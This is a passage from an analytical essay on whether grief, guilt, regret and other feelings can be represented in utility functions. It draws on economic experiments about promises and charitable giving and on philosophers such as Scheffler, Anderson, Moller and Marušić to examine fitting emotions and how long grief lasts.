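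Defenders of direct encoding can reply that these two outcomes leave out something she cares about. "He gets flowers when he expected chocolates" combines two features, just as grief at a death does, and an interaction term can give it a higher utility. This solves the problem of representing her preference, but she still can't choose this outcome directly, because a man who understands her will change his expectations whenever she changes her plan.

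Guilt provides a simpler case. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey, a traveller tips a taxi driver and feels guilty if the driver gets less than he expected. Her utility is

U = (M − t) − θ × max(τ − t, 0)

where M is the money in her wallet, t is the tip, τ is the tip the driver expects, and θ is her sensitivity to guilt. Suppose she has 20, the driver expects 5, and θ is 2.

| Tip | Money left | Cost of guilt | Utility |
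|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Up to 5, each extra unit of tip costs her 1 and reduces her guilt by 2. Beyond 5, tipping more doesn't reduce her guilt. So she tips exactly what the driver expects, and would do the same with any θ above 1. If θ were below 1, she would tip nothing and put up with the guilt.

She can only guess what the driver expects, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg compare his expectation to any other unknown state of the world, like tomorrow's weather. She can therefore work out the expected utility of each tip in the usual way, and her preferences don't change over time. Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that the formula counts every expectation, however unreasonable. If the driver expected everything in her wallet, she might find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing.

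The traveller pays 5 and feels no guilt. She pays that much because she would feel guilty if she paid less. A study of the feelings she has during the trip would therefore miss the effect of guilt on her payment.

In this model, guilt only lowers her utility. If a pill could remove her capacity for guilt, she should take it by her own utility function, because she could then keep all 20 and feel fine. Yudkowsky turned down a similar change when he chose not to train himself out of his unhappiness about deaths. The model would need a separate term for feeling guilty when one has let people down to represent someone who sees guilt the way he sees that unhappiness. That term might look like the interaction term for grief.

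### Experiments on guilt and promises

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested whether people act to avoid letting others down. Each student in the experiment played once, as A or B, with an anonymous partner. A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or go in and let B decide. B could then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10, and gave A $12 unless the die came up one, in which case A got nothing. An A who received nothing therefore couldn't tell which choice B had made.

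Rolling is worth $10 to A on average. Let τ be the probability that B thinks A assigns to B's rolling. B then believes that A expects 10τ, so refusing to roll costs B guilt of 10γτ, where γ is B's sensitivity. B should roll if

14 − 10γτ < 10

which means that γτ has to be more than 0.4. If γ is 0.5, for instance, B rolls only if τ is above 0.8. Between two equally sensitive people, the one who thinks A expects more is more likely to roll.

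In some sessions, B could first write A a message in their own words. After everyone had chosen, the researchers asked the A's to guess how many B's had rolled, and asked the B's to guess the average guess of the A's who went in. They paid $5 for a guess within five percentage points of the correct figure. They also ran sessions in which each player got $7 if A stayed out, to see whether messages still helped when A had less to gain by going in.

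| Share of B's who rolled | No messages | B could write to A |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out pays $5 each | 44% (20 of 45) | 67% (28 of 42) |
| Staying out pays $7 each | 25% (12 of 48) | 49% (24 of 49) |

When A wrote to B instead, only 39% of B's rolled, so communication alone didn't explain the improvement. In all five versions of the experiment, B's who rolled gave higher estimates of how likely A's thought rolling was than B's who didn't. In the $5 version with messages from B, for example, those who rolled put the A's average guess at 73%, compared with 45% for those who didn't. Of the B's who promised to roll, 79% did, compared with 33% of those who could have sent a promise but didn't.

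These results fit the theory, but they don't show that expectations caused the choices. Someone who decides to roll out of kindness may assume that others expected it, in which case the choice produced the belief. B's who promised estimated the A's average guess at 63%, compared with 55% for B's who didn't. That difference in beliefs is small compared with the gap of 46 percentage points in behaviour it would have to explain, although people who already intended to roll may also have been more willing to promise.

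Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the promise from the expectation. In the experiment, 192 students in Jena played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. In each round, two students exchanged messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one of them to decide, with the same payoffs as B but in euros. In half of the pairs, it also gave the decider a new partner from another pair. Only the deciders knew about the switch, and they could read their new partner's earlier conversation. So a partner who had received a promise would expect the same whether or not they were still paired with the person who made it.

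If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, they should also fulfil expectations that someone else's promise created. The deciders who had promised to roll behaved as follows.

| Partner at the time of the decision | Decider's belief about the partner's expectation (0 to 1) | Rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new partner who had a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
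| A new partner who had no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Behaviour differed significantly between the first two rows even though beliefs didn't, and it hardly differed between the second and third rows even though beliefs did. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own promises for the sake of keeping them, but added that guilt could still be the motive, and that the two explanations may differ only on whether people feel guilty for disappointing someone's expectation or for breaking their word.

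If guilt comes from breaking one's word, the utility function needs no variable for anyone's expectations. "I promised and I did not roll" is a feature of the outcome, and the function can represent it with the same kind of interaction term as grief at a death. Vanberg's result therefore supports direct encoding more than belief-dependent utility, at least where people have made promises.

Later experiments haven't settled the question. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repetition of the 2006 experiment, designed to remove any concern about what the experimenters might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a bare promise or nothing, and found that they behaved much as they did without messages. If people simply disliked breaking their word, the bare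 promises should have been effective too. Charness and Dufwenberg took their results as mainly supporting guilt over expectations, with some support for another motive. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey, some experiments favour one explanation and some the other.

### A choice with no rational plan

Disappointment raises a harder problem than guilt, because it depends on the agent's own expectations, and those depend partly on what the agent plans to do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg write the utility of an agent who receives m as

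U = m − θ × max(E − (m + k), 0)

Here E is the amount the agent expected, θ is their sensitivity to disappointment, and k is a shortfall they can tolerate without being disappointed. The agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble with an even chance of 2 or 0. Let k be 0.5 and θ be 4.

Suppose the agent plans to take the sure amount and so expects 0.5. If they gambled instead and got 0, they would fall short by only 0.5, which they can tolerate. The gamble would therefore cause no disappointment and be worth 1 on average, so they should gamble.

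If the agent instead plans to gamble, they expect 1. Getting 0 would fall short by 1, which is 0.5 more than they can tolerate, so the penalty would be 4 × 0.5 = 2. The gamble is therefore worth (½ × 2) + (½ × −2) = 0. The sure amount falls short by a tolerable 0.5 and is worth 0.5, so they should take it.

| | Plans to take the sure 0.5 | Plans to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected amount | 0.5 | 1 |
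| Utility of the sure 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of the gamble | 1 | 0 |

Whichever option the agent plans to choose, the other is better. The same thing happens for any θ above 2.

Under either plan, the agent clearly ranks the two options, so their preferences aren't incomplete or circular. They have no rational plan because the utility of an outcome depends on what they planned. A rational plan then has to be the best one given the expectations that come with it, and neither option meets that condition. If utility didn't depend on the plan, at least one of any finite number of options would have the highest expected utility, and the agent could plan to choose it.

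A random plan works. If the agent plans to gamble with probability q, they expect 0.5 + 0.5q. The sure amount is still worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth 1 − q, so the two are equally good when q is ½. Kőszegi proves that a personal equilibrium always exists in a similar model if people can randomise. Randomising gives the theory an answer here, but it is odd advice. The agent has to be unsure what they will do, and because they are indifferent when the time comes, they have no reason to keep the probability at exactly ½.

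Removing the tolerance creates the opposite difficulty. With k at 0 and θ still at 4, an agent who plans to take the sure amount gets 0.5 from it and would get 0 from the gamble. An agent who plans to gamble gets −1 from gambling and would get −1.5 from the sure amount, which would now be a disappointment. Both plans are rational, because the agent would do worse by departing from either one, although the first is worth 0.5 and the second −1.

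Both problems depend on when expectations form. The first models of disappointment, developed in the 1980s by David Bell and by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, compare the result with what the agent expects after making a final choice. In these models, if k is 0.5, choosing the sure amount is worth 0.5 and choosing the gamble is worth 0, so the agent takes the sure amount. This approach is realistic if the agent chooses long enough before the result for expectations to adjust. The agent lacks a rational plan only if their expectations are already fixed when they choose.

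### Regret and what people find out

The regret in Allais's problem concerned a lottery whose result the agent would see, but people often have to guess what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In *Regret in Games*, Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026) define regret as the gap between what a player gets and what they believe, at the end of the game, they could have got by choosing differently. Other recent work has looked at particular settings, with Bergemann and colleagues (2025) studying auctions and Cerrone, Feri and Neary (2025) examining regret-related motives in certain games where players move only once.

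One example shows why beliefs matter. A player can take a sure payoff of 1 or a gamble that pays 2 or 0. Suppose the gamble pays 2 with probability 0.6, and each unit of regret lowers the player's utility by 2.

| | Player always learns how the risk turned out | Player learns only by taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the sure 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility of the risk | 0.4 | 0.4 |

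A player who takes the sure 1 and learns that the risk would have paid 2 feels one unit of regret, which lowers their utility from 1 to −1. The risk pays 2 with probability 0.6, so the expected utility of taking the sure 1 is (0.6 × −1) + (0.4 × 1) = −0.2. If they never find out, they compare their 1 with the risk's average of 1.2, and regret lowers their utility by only 0.4. So they take the risk if they will learn the result anyway, and take the sure 1 if doing so keeps them from finding out.

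In ordinary game theory, what players learn after the game makes no difference, but here it can reverse the player's choice. Battigalli and colleagues also show that regret has no effect in a one-person game like this if the player always learns the result and regret is proportional to the loss. In the left-hand column, the player takes the risk, just as someone who cared only about money would.

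Other players can exploit this. An agency offers Bob a job, and he asks for more time because he may get a better offer elsewhere. If Bob would later find out whether the better offer was available, he would turn the job down rather than risk regretting his decision, so the agency gives him more time. If he would never find out, he would accept under pressure, so the agency refuses to wait.

What a person can find out about a gamble they declined also depends on the kind of chance involved. Someone who stays out of the stock market can later see exactly what they would have made, but someone who flips a coin at home instead of betting at a casino will never know how the bet would have gone.

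Regret depends on beliefs about what chance and the other players would have done. Unlike disappointment, it doesn't depend on what the agent planned, so the agent's preferences stay consistent over time and the agent always has at least one best strategy. The problem in the disappointment case therefore came from the agent's plan affecting utility, and a utility function can include beliefs without causing that problem.

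Players in these models want to avoid regret, so they will avoid information that could cause it. Suppose a daughter chose an operation for her father and it killed him. If she only wanted less regret, she would prefer not to know whether he would have lived without it. If she thought she ought to regret a bad decision, she might want to know, even though knowing could hurt more.

### Grief and degrees of belief

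Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey lists grief among the emotions that other researchers have discussed, and suggests that many of those emotions may depend on beliefs, but it doesn't model grief. They distinguish an emotion's valence, which is how good or bad it is to have, from its action tendency, which is how it affects what people do next. Their models of guilt include only valence, and a related theory of anger includes only action tendency. In the four-outcome example, the −5 is the valence of grief. The 8 is the value that the agent places on responding to a death with grief, so it is neither a valence nor an action tendency.

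The economists' models of self-esteem come closer, because people in them care about what sort of person they are, but their utility depends on what they believe about themselves. A student may go without sleep before an exam so that a bad result won't show that they lack ability. Similarly, a man who only wanted to think of himself as someone who would mourn his friends might avoid anything that could prove him wrong. Yudkowsky's remark that he would be less valuable if he didn't feel bad about deaths was about the feeling itself, and falsely believing he had it would not have been enough.

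The value of grief may still depend on beliefs about the death. Hurka's view of mistaken attitudes suggested splitting the 8 into 5 for grieving at a death one believes in and 3 more if the death is real. Take again the agent who can prevent grief with a drug after hearing a report that is true with probability p. If the 5 grows in proportion to the agent's confidence, the expected gain from grieving is

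5p + 3p − 5 = 8p − 5

This is the same as for the original function, which had no variable for belief, so the agent makes the same choices.

Belief makes a difference if its value isn't proportional to probability, as with the anxiety over the genetic test. Suppose the agent gets the full 5 for grieving whenever they think the death is more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. Above a probability of ½, the expected gain from grieving is then 5 + 3p − 5 = 3p, which is positive. An agent who is 60% sure of the death would therefore grieve, for an expected gain of 1.8. Under the original function, the same agent would take the drug, because grieving has an expected loss of 0.2.

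## The view that feelings are responses to value, not goods to produce

All the utility functions so far, with or without beliefs, treat grief as part of the outcome, something the agent can prefer to have or to lack. Some philosophers disagree. They think that when a woman grieves for her friend, her grief is part of how she values the friend, not a second thing she values.

### Grief as part of valuing someone

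The moral philosopher Samuel Scheffler worked out an account of this kind in a 2010 essay called "Valuing". Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gives a short version, on which valuing something normally involves four things:

- a belief that it is valuable;
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances;
- a disposition to experience those emotions as merited;
- a disposition to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action.

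A mother who values her son is proud when he does well and anxious when he is late, and she would grieve if he died. If she could feel none of this, it would be hard to say in what sense she valued him. In *Death Afterlife Justice and Value*, Scheffler told his interviewer, Marshall, that his account rules out the idea that valuing is simply a kind of desiring or believing. A utility function represents something like desire, so on this account it captures only part of valuing a person.

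This suggests another reading of Yudkowsky's remark that he would be less valuable if he didn't feel bad about people dying. He may have meant that someone who felt nothing would not fully value other people. If so, it was odd for Eby to ask what the feeling was for, just as it would be odd to ask a father what he hopes to gain by being fond of his children.

Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, treats Scheffler's four conditions as requirements for valuing something non-instrumentally, and argues that one of them, believing that the thing is valuable, isn't necessary. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, Rafael starts watching the matches in pubs, is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and thinks his frustration is appropriate. He still doesn't believe football is a worthy pursuit,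 but Kubala thinks he values it anyway. If that is right, the emotions matter more to valuing than the belief does, which helps the case for counting grief as part of valuing.

Scheffler's account still leaves open that someone could value a person without being disposed to grieve, because he says "normally" and asks for a range of emotions without naming any that must be in it. In *Love and Death*, Moller (2007) imagines a species, the Super-resilient, who would walk through fire for their husbands and wives. When a spouse drops dead in front of them, they shrug and turn to the television. They seem to have the belief, the reasons for action and most of the emotions, and to lack only grief, so it would be a stretch to say that they never valued their spouses. Yudkowsky's imagined AI is further from Scheffler's account, since it might feel nothing at all.

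### Responding to a value and promoting it

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues more broadly against treating every value as something to bring about. She holds that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. People love their children, respect strangers, admire a great pianist and use a hammer. For her, calling something valuable means that it makes sense to value it in one of these ways. Producing more of a thing is one response to its value, and often not the right one. For example, a man who respects his opponent plays fairly against her but doesn't try to create more opponents.

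Anderson also holds that states of affairs mostly have only extrinsic value. I care that my friend is well because I care about her, and it would mean little to me otherwise. A utility function ranks outcomes, which are states of affairs, so on her view it measures something whose importance comes from the people involved.

The difference can affect what an agent does. Suppose a man is going to lose three friends in one year. If he grieves for the first, he will be too exhausted to grieve for the others, but a drug that numbs him now would leave him able to grieve for both of them later. Using the numbers from the four-outcome example, in which a mourned death is worth −97 and an unmourned one −100, and adding the three deaths together, his options are:

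- refuse the drug: −97 − 100 − 100 = −297;
- take the drug: −100 − 97 − 97 = −294.

He takes the drug, and so gets as much fitting grief as he can. Anyone who thinks of grief as a response to a particular person will find this perverse, because mourning two other people doesn't make up for not mourning the first. A decision theorist can make the man refuse the drug by adding a large enough penalty for numbing oneself after a friend's death. But we would be choosing the penalty to fit a verdict we had already reached by thinking about what he owed his friend.

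Anderson's approach also avoids the problem that large numbers of mourners pose for Hurka's rules, which treat fitting attitudes as goods. If grief is only a response to the loss, there are no goods to add up across mourners. Thirty-four people grieving at a funeral are all responding as they should, but their grief doesn't make the death any less bad.

### The demon who wants to be admired

Suppose a petty, cruel demon will torture you unless you admire him. You have an excellent reason to want to admire him, and if a pill would make you do so, you should probably take it. But there is still nothing admirable about him. Admiring him would be useful but not fitting, because a fitting attitude is one that its object merits, as danger merits fear and loss merits grief. Philosophers call the threat the wrong kind of reason for admiring him.

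The example causes most trouble for people who want to define value in terms of attitudes. If "valuable" just means "such that there is reason to admire or favour it", the threat makes the demon valuable. They have to exclude reasons like the threat, but they can't do so by saying that the demon isn't really good, because goodness is what they are trying to define. Almost everyone agrees that the threat should be excluded, but there is still no agreed way to distinguish reasons like it from the reasons that make something valuable.

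In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić (2018) applies the distinction to grief, starting from his mother's sudden death at 55. He grieved because she had died, not because grieving was good for him. He compares whether grief is good for the griever to whether a belief is good for the believer. An offer of money to believe that it is raining gives a person a motive to believe it but no evidence of rain. Similarly, learning that grief was bad for his health would not have ended his grief at once, but learning that his mother was alive would have.

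A term that rewarded grief as such would work like the demon's threat. Suppose we added 8G to a utility function in which grief lowers utility by 5. The agent would then gain 3 by grieving even when nobody had died. The interaction term 8DG avoids this because it applies only when there has been a death, and to that extent it fits the idea that grief needs an object that merits it.

It still leaves something out. Suppose a demon imposes a penalty of 10 on the agent for not grieving for a friend who is alive and well, or for grieving for a friend who has died.

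| Situation | No grief | Grief | Agent prefers | Is grief fitting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend dies, no demon | −100 | −97 | Grief | Yes |
| Friend lives, demon punishes not grieving | −10 | −5 | Grief | No |
| Friend dies, demon punishes grieving | −100 | −107 | No grief | Yes |

In the first two rows the agent prefers to grieve. The friend's death merits grief, while the demon has only made grief worth having, but the utility function does not include this difference. In the last row the agent would rather feel nothing, although the death merits grief as much as ever. An agent can therefore prefer a feeling that the situation does not merit, or prefer to avoid one that it does.

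The 8 also cannot be anyone's reason for grieving. If we ask a woman why she is crying, we expect her to say that her friend is dead. If she answers instead that she places a high value on crying at deaths, she has given the wrong kind of reason.

### Smith's visit to the hospital

An agent might have the right preferences about its own feelings and still spoil the feelings by pursuing them. *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (Stocker, 1976) gives the best-known case. You are in hospital recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith visits you again. You tell him what a good friend he is. He protests that he is only doing what he thinks is his duty, or what will do the most good. At first you take this for modesty, but as you talk, you realize he means it. You were not his reason for coming, and the visit loses much of what made it welcome.

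Michael Stocker thinks that most modern ethical theories put people in Smith's position. If we are moved by what those theories count as valuable, we miss goods such as friendship and love, but if we are moved by our friends, our motives don't match our values. Stocker calls this split between motives and values "schizophrenia" in his title.

Smith's answer would hardly have been better if he had said that he wanted to be the kind of person who visits his friends. Someone who grieves in order to be a person who grieves seems open to the same complaint. Marušić retells an example that Richard Moran took from a novel by Kingsley Amis. A married man spends an evening with another woman and is ashamed of himself. Then he thinks he is rather a good chap for being ashamed. His shame is now mixed with self-satisfaction, and when he notices this he likes himself even less. The same could happen with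 grief. A man who is glad to find himself so upset at his brother's funeral has, at least for that moment, stopped thinking about his brother.

Peter Railton's 1984 article "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" is a well-known reply on behalf of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of what we do depends on its consequences. Railton notes that people often do better at something by not aiming at it. A tennis player who thinks only about winning may win more often if he becomes absorbed in the game. Similarly, Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to lead a life with good consequences, but doesn't decide everything by calculating them. In his example, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife Linda when she seems depressed. He goes because he loves her. He would try to change his life if he came to believe that a life with attachments like this one could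 not be justified, but that isn't his reason for making the trip.

Many consequentialists accept something similar. In *Morality and Virtue*, Copp and Sobel (2004) describe a version on which people should act from virtue, without consciously aiming at the greatest good, if this produces more good. Critics call such theories self-effacing because, under them, people should be moved by something other than the theory. According to Barry (2016), in *Schizophrenia and the Virtues of Self-Effacement*, Stocker attacks them for this reason.

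Railton's reply works well for grief. A preference for being someone who grieves can guide a person's choices about what to be like, such as whether to take a drug that removes grief, but it needn't be on their mind at the funeral. Yudkowsky made this kind of choice when he decided not to train the feeling away, and when somebody dies, he can simply think about them.

A man who wants to be pained by his friends' deaths may even be better placed than Juan, because he wants to respond to the friends themselves. The total good that lives like Juan's do would justify his way of life, but that good has nothing in particular to do with Linda, and she might not like to hear about it. A friend who found out what the man wants would have little to complain of, unless the man kept checking whether he was upset enough.

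### How long grief should last

Eby thought unhappiness should last no longer than it takes to notice the signal. Moller discusses a general principle of this kind, the Adaptive Theory, which ranks the ways of reacting to a loss by how well they serve the bereaved person's own interests.

If that is the standard, most people seem to do rather well. Moller collects studies of people whose spouse had died. In one, nearly half did not show even mild depression. In another, two months after the death was the only point at which the bereaved had significantly more symptoms of depression and other psychological problems than a comparison group. Around a tenth of bereaved spouses report a dramatic increase in well-being. Most of these figures are self-reported, which Moller thinks is likely to exaggerate distress, because other people expect the bereaved to grieve. He also points out that some people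 never recover, and that the risk of dying rises sharply after the death of a spouse. *On the Appropriateness of Grief to Its Object* notes that the findings and their implications are controversial.

Moller argues that recovering quickly from a spouse's death doesn't show a lack of love. Husbands and wives make sacrifices for each other and suffer at each other's smallest misfortunes, which is good evidence of love. People also get over being denied tenure or injuring their spines much faster than they expect, and nobody concludes that they didn't care about those things. He still sees two reasons to regret recovering so fast. First, a husband whose widow is soon as happy as before may have been less important to her than he thought, like a pitcher whose team plays just as well after he leaves. Second, emotions are part of how people take in the value of things, so someone who barely feels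 a loss hasn't fully grasped it. For this reason, Moller describes resilience as a useful kind of blindness.

To test these reasons, Moller compares the Super-resilient with an opposite species, the Sub-resilient, who feel a spouse's death as keenly after fifty years as after half an hour. They are extremely unhappy, and they think we are shallow. Moller thinks we can't dismiss what they care about as we would dismiss the attractions of cowardice, though he doesn't recommend living like them and accepts that the Adaptive Theory may be right about which reaction is best overall.

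Moller's second reason gives grief a value that Eby's questions didn't cover. Feeling the loss is part of understanding it, so the grief isn't a means to a later benefit. Still, someone who wanted only the understanding would be content with any other state of mind that provided it.

Marušić's difficulty is that his reason for grieving never went away. Within a few weeks of his mother's death he could live much as he had before, and in time he hardly grieved at all, though she was still dead and still mattered to him. His children and his job made it good to recover, but these are reasons of the wrong kind, like the demon's threat. They made it important for him not to grieve, but they didn't give him any less to grieve about. Eby's answer to his own question has the same problem.

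One response is that reasons for grief never expire, so anyone who stops grieving grieves less than they should. Marušić rejects it because something seems wrong with a person who stays stuck in grief. The American psychiatric manual published in 2013 proposed a disorder of persistent grief, which doctors could diagnose in adults only after twelve months.

The philosopher Krister Bykvist suggests that distance in time works like distance between people. It is fitting for me to grieve less for your mother than for mine, and likewise less for a death long ago than for one last week. Marušić responds by imagining that you and your mother are in a car accident. She dies, and you wake from a coma ten years later. Hearing that she died ten years ago rather than yesterday would be no relief. He concludes that when people have less reason to grieve, it is because they have already grieved, not because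 time has passed.

This matters to anyone who tries to write the duration of grief into a utility function. Suppose grieving costs 5 a year for as long as it lasts, while its value as a fitting response starts at 8 a year and halves with each year that passes. The agent prefers to grieve for as long as

8 × 2⁻ᵗ > 5

where t is the time in years. That gives about eight months, so a defender of direct encoding can offer Eby a date. But if t runs from the death, a daughter who wakes from a ten-year coma values fitting grief at 8 × 2⁻¹⁰, or less than 0.01, and should prefer to feel nothing. To get her case right, t has to measure how long she has been grieving. Even then, the formula only says that the value halves. It gives no reason why it should, when the death is as bad as it ever was.

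Grief might end because it heals an injury, or because it is a kind of work that the mourner eventually finishes. Marušić thinks there is truth in both ideas, but neither makes sense from the mourner's own point of view. People who are healing or working look forward to being done, whereas mourners often dread the end of their grief because it seems to them that they will have stopped caring. He thinks mourners can attend to the person who died or to themselves as people going through a process, but not to both together. He calls this "double vision" and concludes that reasons for grief do expire, although we can't understand why.

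Marušić leaves a lot unexplained, and some of the mystery may come from what he takes grief to be about. *On the Appropriateness of Grief to Its Object* argues that the whole worry depends on assumptions about grief's object. Martha Nussbaum, whom Marušić quotes, wrote that over eight years her mother went from being an important part of her life to having been one. If grief is partly about the gap a death leaves in the mourner's life, there is less to grieve as that life changes. Marušić replies that his mother's absence when his children were born seemed a further loss and, if anything, a reason to grieve more.

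Scheffler returned to the problem in *One Life to Lead* (2025), which Thomas Nagel reviewed in the London Review of Books in February 2026. On Scheffler's account, grief keeps a person from making plans and carrying them out as usual, and fixes their attention on the past. The person had reasons to get on with life all along, and these gradually prevail, so grief ends without any new reason appearing. This also explains why gratitude needn't fade in the same way, since a person can be grateful for decades while still making plans and carrying them out.

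Marušić would probably say that these are the same wrong kind of reasons as before. But Scheffler accepts that the death remains a loss, and offers these reasons to show that other things also have a claim on the mourner. That seems enough to explain why recovering isn't disloyal, and why someone who never recovers is missing something.

Either account helps explain why Yudkowsky didn't specify a length of time. Unlike a gardener, who can say when he will finish weeding because he decided what to weed, mourners don't decide when their grief will end.

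### Preferring a fitting response

A person can still want to have the feeling as well. Scheffler comes close to saying so. He asks his audience to imagine learning that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their deaths. Most people would be dismayed. He says that they care in the first instance about the destruction of the Earth, not their own distress, but he grants that the distress "might matter to us too".

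A defender of direct encoding needs only that concession. The fact that a feeling is fitting doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do about it. A joke may merit laughter even if I don't care whether I laugh. But a man offered a drug against grief must accept or refuse it, and if he refuses because he wants to respond to his friend's death as it deserves, he prefers the outcome in which he grieves. If his other preferences are coherent too, some utility function represents them all, and it will contain an interaction term between her death and his grief. He prefers grief only as a response to her death, so he hasn't mistaken it for a free-standing good.

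The term has to be more exact than before. G should stand for grief that the agent feels because the friend has died, which excludes grief felt to satisfy a demon and perhaps grief that someone produces artificially. The numbers also can't vary independently. Suppose the man stops caring about his friend, so that her death would now be worth −1 to him instead of −100. If the 8 and the 5 stayed the same, a mourned death would be worth −1 − 5 + 8 = 2, and he would rather mourn her death than have her live. If grieving for her is part of valuing her, as Scheffler thinks, the 8 has to shrink along with the 100.

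## Can valuing a feeling for its own sake be told from valuing its effects?

A man who wants to respond to his friend's death as it deserves may also expect to gain something from grieving. In principle, a simple test of whether the gain is his only reason is whether he would still prefer to grieve if every effect he expects from grief would occur whether or not he grieved. If he wanted grief only for its effects, he would then have no reason to accept the pain.

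### Holding the effects fixed

Suppose Adam, Ben and Carl have each lost a friend, and the pain of grieving has a value of −5 for each of them, as in the four-outcome example. Adam values grief at 8 as a response to the death and expects no further effects from it. Ben places no value on grief as a response, but he thinks grieving makes his family more likely to stay close, and he values this effect at 8. Carl values grief as a response at 4 and its effect on his family at 4.

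| | Value of the response | Value of the effect | Gain from grieving | Gain with the effect held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| Carl | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

All three prefer to grieve by the same margin. If they learn that their families will be just as close either way, Adam still wants to grieve and Ben doesn't, which is what the test should show. But Carl, like Ben, now prefers to feel nothing. He values grief for its own sake, but not enough to make up for the pain.

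A person who still wants the feeling when its effect is held fixed has a terminal value for it, but a person who gives it up may have one too, because the pain can outweigh that value. It would help to compare the grief with a headache that hurts exactly as much and that nobody values. With the effect still fixed, Carl would give up 5 to avoid the headache but only 1 to avoid the grief, so he must value the grief itself at 4. Ben would give up 5 to avoid either, so he doesn't value the grief itself.

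Some effects of a feeling are hard to hold fixed even in a thought experiment. For example, a man may take satisfaction in knowing that he would grieve for his friends. To separate that satisfaction from the grief, we would have to imagine a drug that removes his capacity for grief but leaves him certain that he still has it. He would gladly take the drug if he wanted only the satisfaction.

### The trouble with imagining it

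Nobody can offer a mourner most of these choices, so people usually run the test in their heads. This makes it much weaker. Ben may sincerely try to suppose that grief makes no difference to his family, and still picture them drawing together at the funeral. If he goes on counting a fraction k of the usual effect without noticing, grieving seems to him to be worth

8k − 5

This is positive whenever k is more than 5/8. Ben could therefore set aside a third of the effect, find that he still wanted to grieve, and wrongly conclude that he wanted grief for its own sake.

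This mistake might be common because of how people come to value things. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, hypothesizes that values are concepts covering situations in which a person has previously received rewards, and that the brain records the value partly as a good or bad feeling attached to the concept. After an assault on a particular street, for example, a person may come to feel fear at the thought of walking there again. If the hypothesis is right, Ben's idea of mourning may carry a good feeling left over from funerals that did bring his family together, and an instruction to ignore his family won't remove it.

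Sotala would add that Ben has come to value mourning for its own sake, because on this hypothesis he values the learned concept itself. That may be right. But a preference that would fade after two or three funerals without that effect is different from one that would last, and Ben can't tell which he has by thinking for five minutes.

Yudkowsky's statement that he didn't expect any particular consequences from his unhappiness came from a test like this. It is some evidence, since he knew what he was being asked, but he could have made Ben's mistake. Researchers have tried to get better evidence by actually removing an effect and watching what people do.

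### Gifts that change nothing

Economists have run one version of the test on charitable giving. In a model by the economist James Andreoni, a donor's utility is

U = u(x, G, g)

where x is what the donor keeps, G is the total that the charity receives and g is the donor's own gift. A donor who cares only about the charity's work has no use for g, while one who cares only about the act of giving has no use for G. Andreoni called the benefit people get from giving itself a "warm glow". An ordinary gift raises G and g together, so it doesn't show which of them the donor cares about.

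In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman (2008) held G fixed. Each of 144 students at a university in Minnesota chose one of ten charities, to which the experimenters promised $10. The student then got $10 and could give any part of it to the charity, but the experimenters cut their own contribution by the same amount. A student who gave $2 went home with $8, and the charity still received $10. In the last of the six sessions, both sums were $15. The students decided anonymously, under code numbers.

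Afterwards, the researchers asked how much a charity would have received in total if the student had passed it $5. Only 72% of those who answered got this right, although the instructions had stated the rule in capital letters. Among the 102 students who understood, 57% gave something, and the average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was 21% of the money. In similar experiments where gifts did add to what the charity received, people gave between 30% and 50%. Comparisons between experiments are rough, but a good part of the giving seems not to depend on increasing what the charity receives.

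From the third session on, students took a short quiz about the rule just before they decided.

| | Sessions 1 and 2 (no quiz) | Sessions 3 to 6 (quiz) |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the rule, when asked afterwards | 55% | 78% |
| Gave something, among those who understood | 77% of 22 | 51% of 80 |
| Average gift, among those who understood | 19% | 21% |

Fewer people gave after the quiz, perhaps because it made them realize that the gift was pointless. But students in the first two sessions could choose to have their names listed as donors, which may have led some of them to give.

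The wrong answers are evidence that people may not follow the conditions of a thought experiment. More than a quarter of these students didn't take in one sentence that removed one effect, even with their own money at stake. It is much harder for a mourner to set aside every way grief has ever helped anyone.

Crumpler and Grossman did not remove every effect either. Each dollar that a student gave saved the experimenters a dollar, so some students may have given out of kindness to the experimenters, or because they guessed that the experimenters wanted them to. Making the experimenters the recipients can measure this kindness separately, and *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) added such a treatment to the same design.

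Warm glow need not be a feeling, despite its name. The g in Andreoni's formula stands for a gift. A student might give $2 to a cancer charity for the pleasant feeling, or out of habit, out of duty, or because they want to be one of the people who paid. The experiment shows that many people want something from giving besides the good it does, but not whether that something is a feeling. If it is, the gift was only a means to it. To find out, researchers would have to hold the donor's feelings fixed as well.

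### Sad people and a pill

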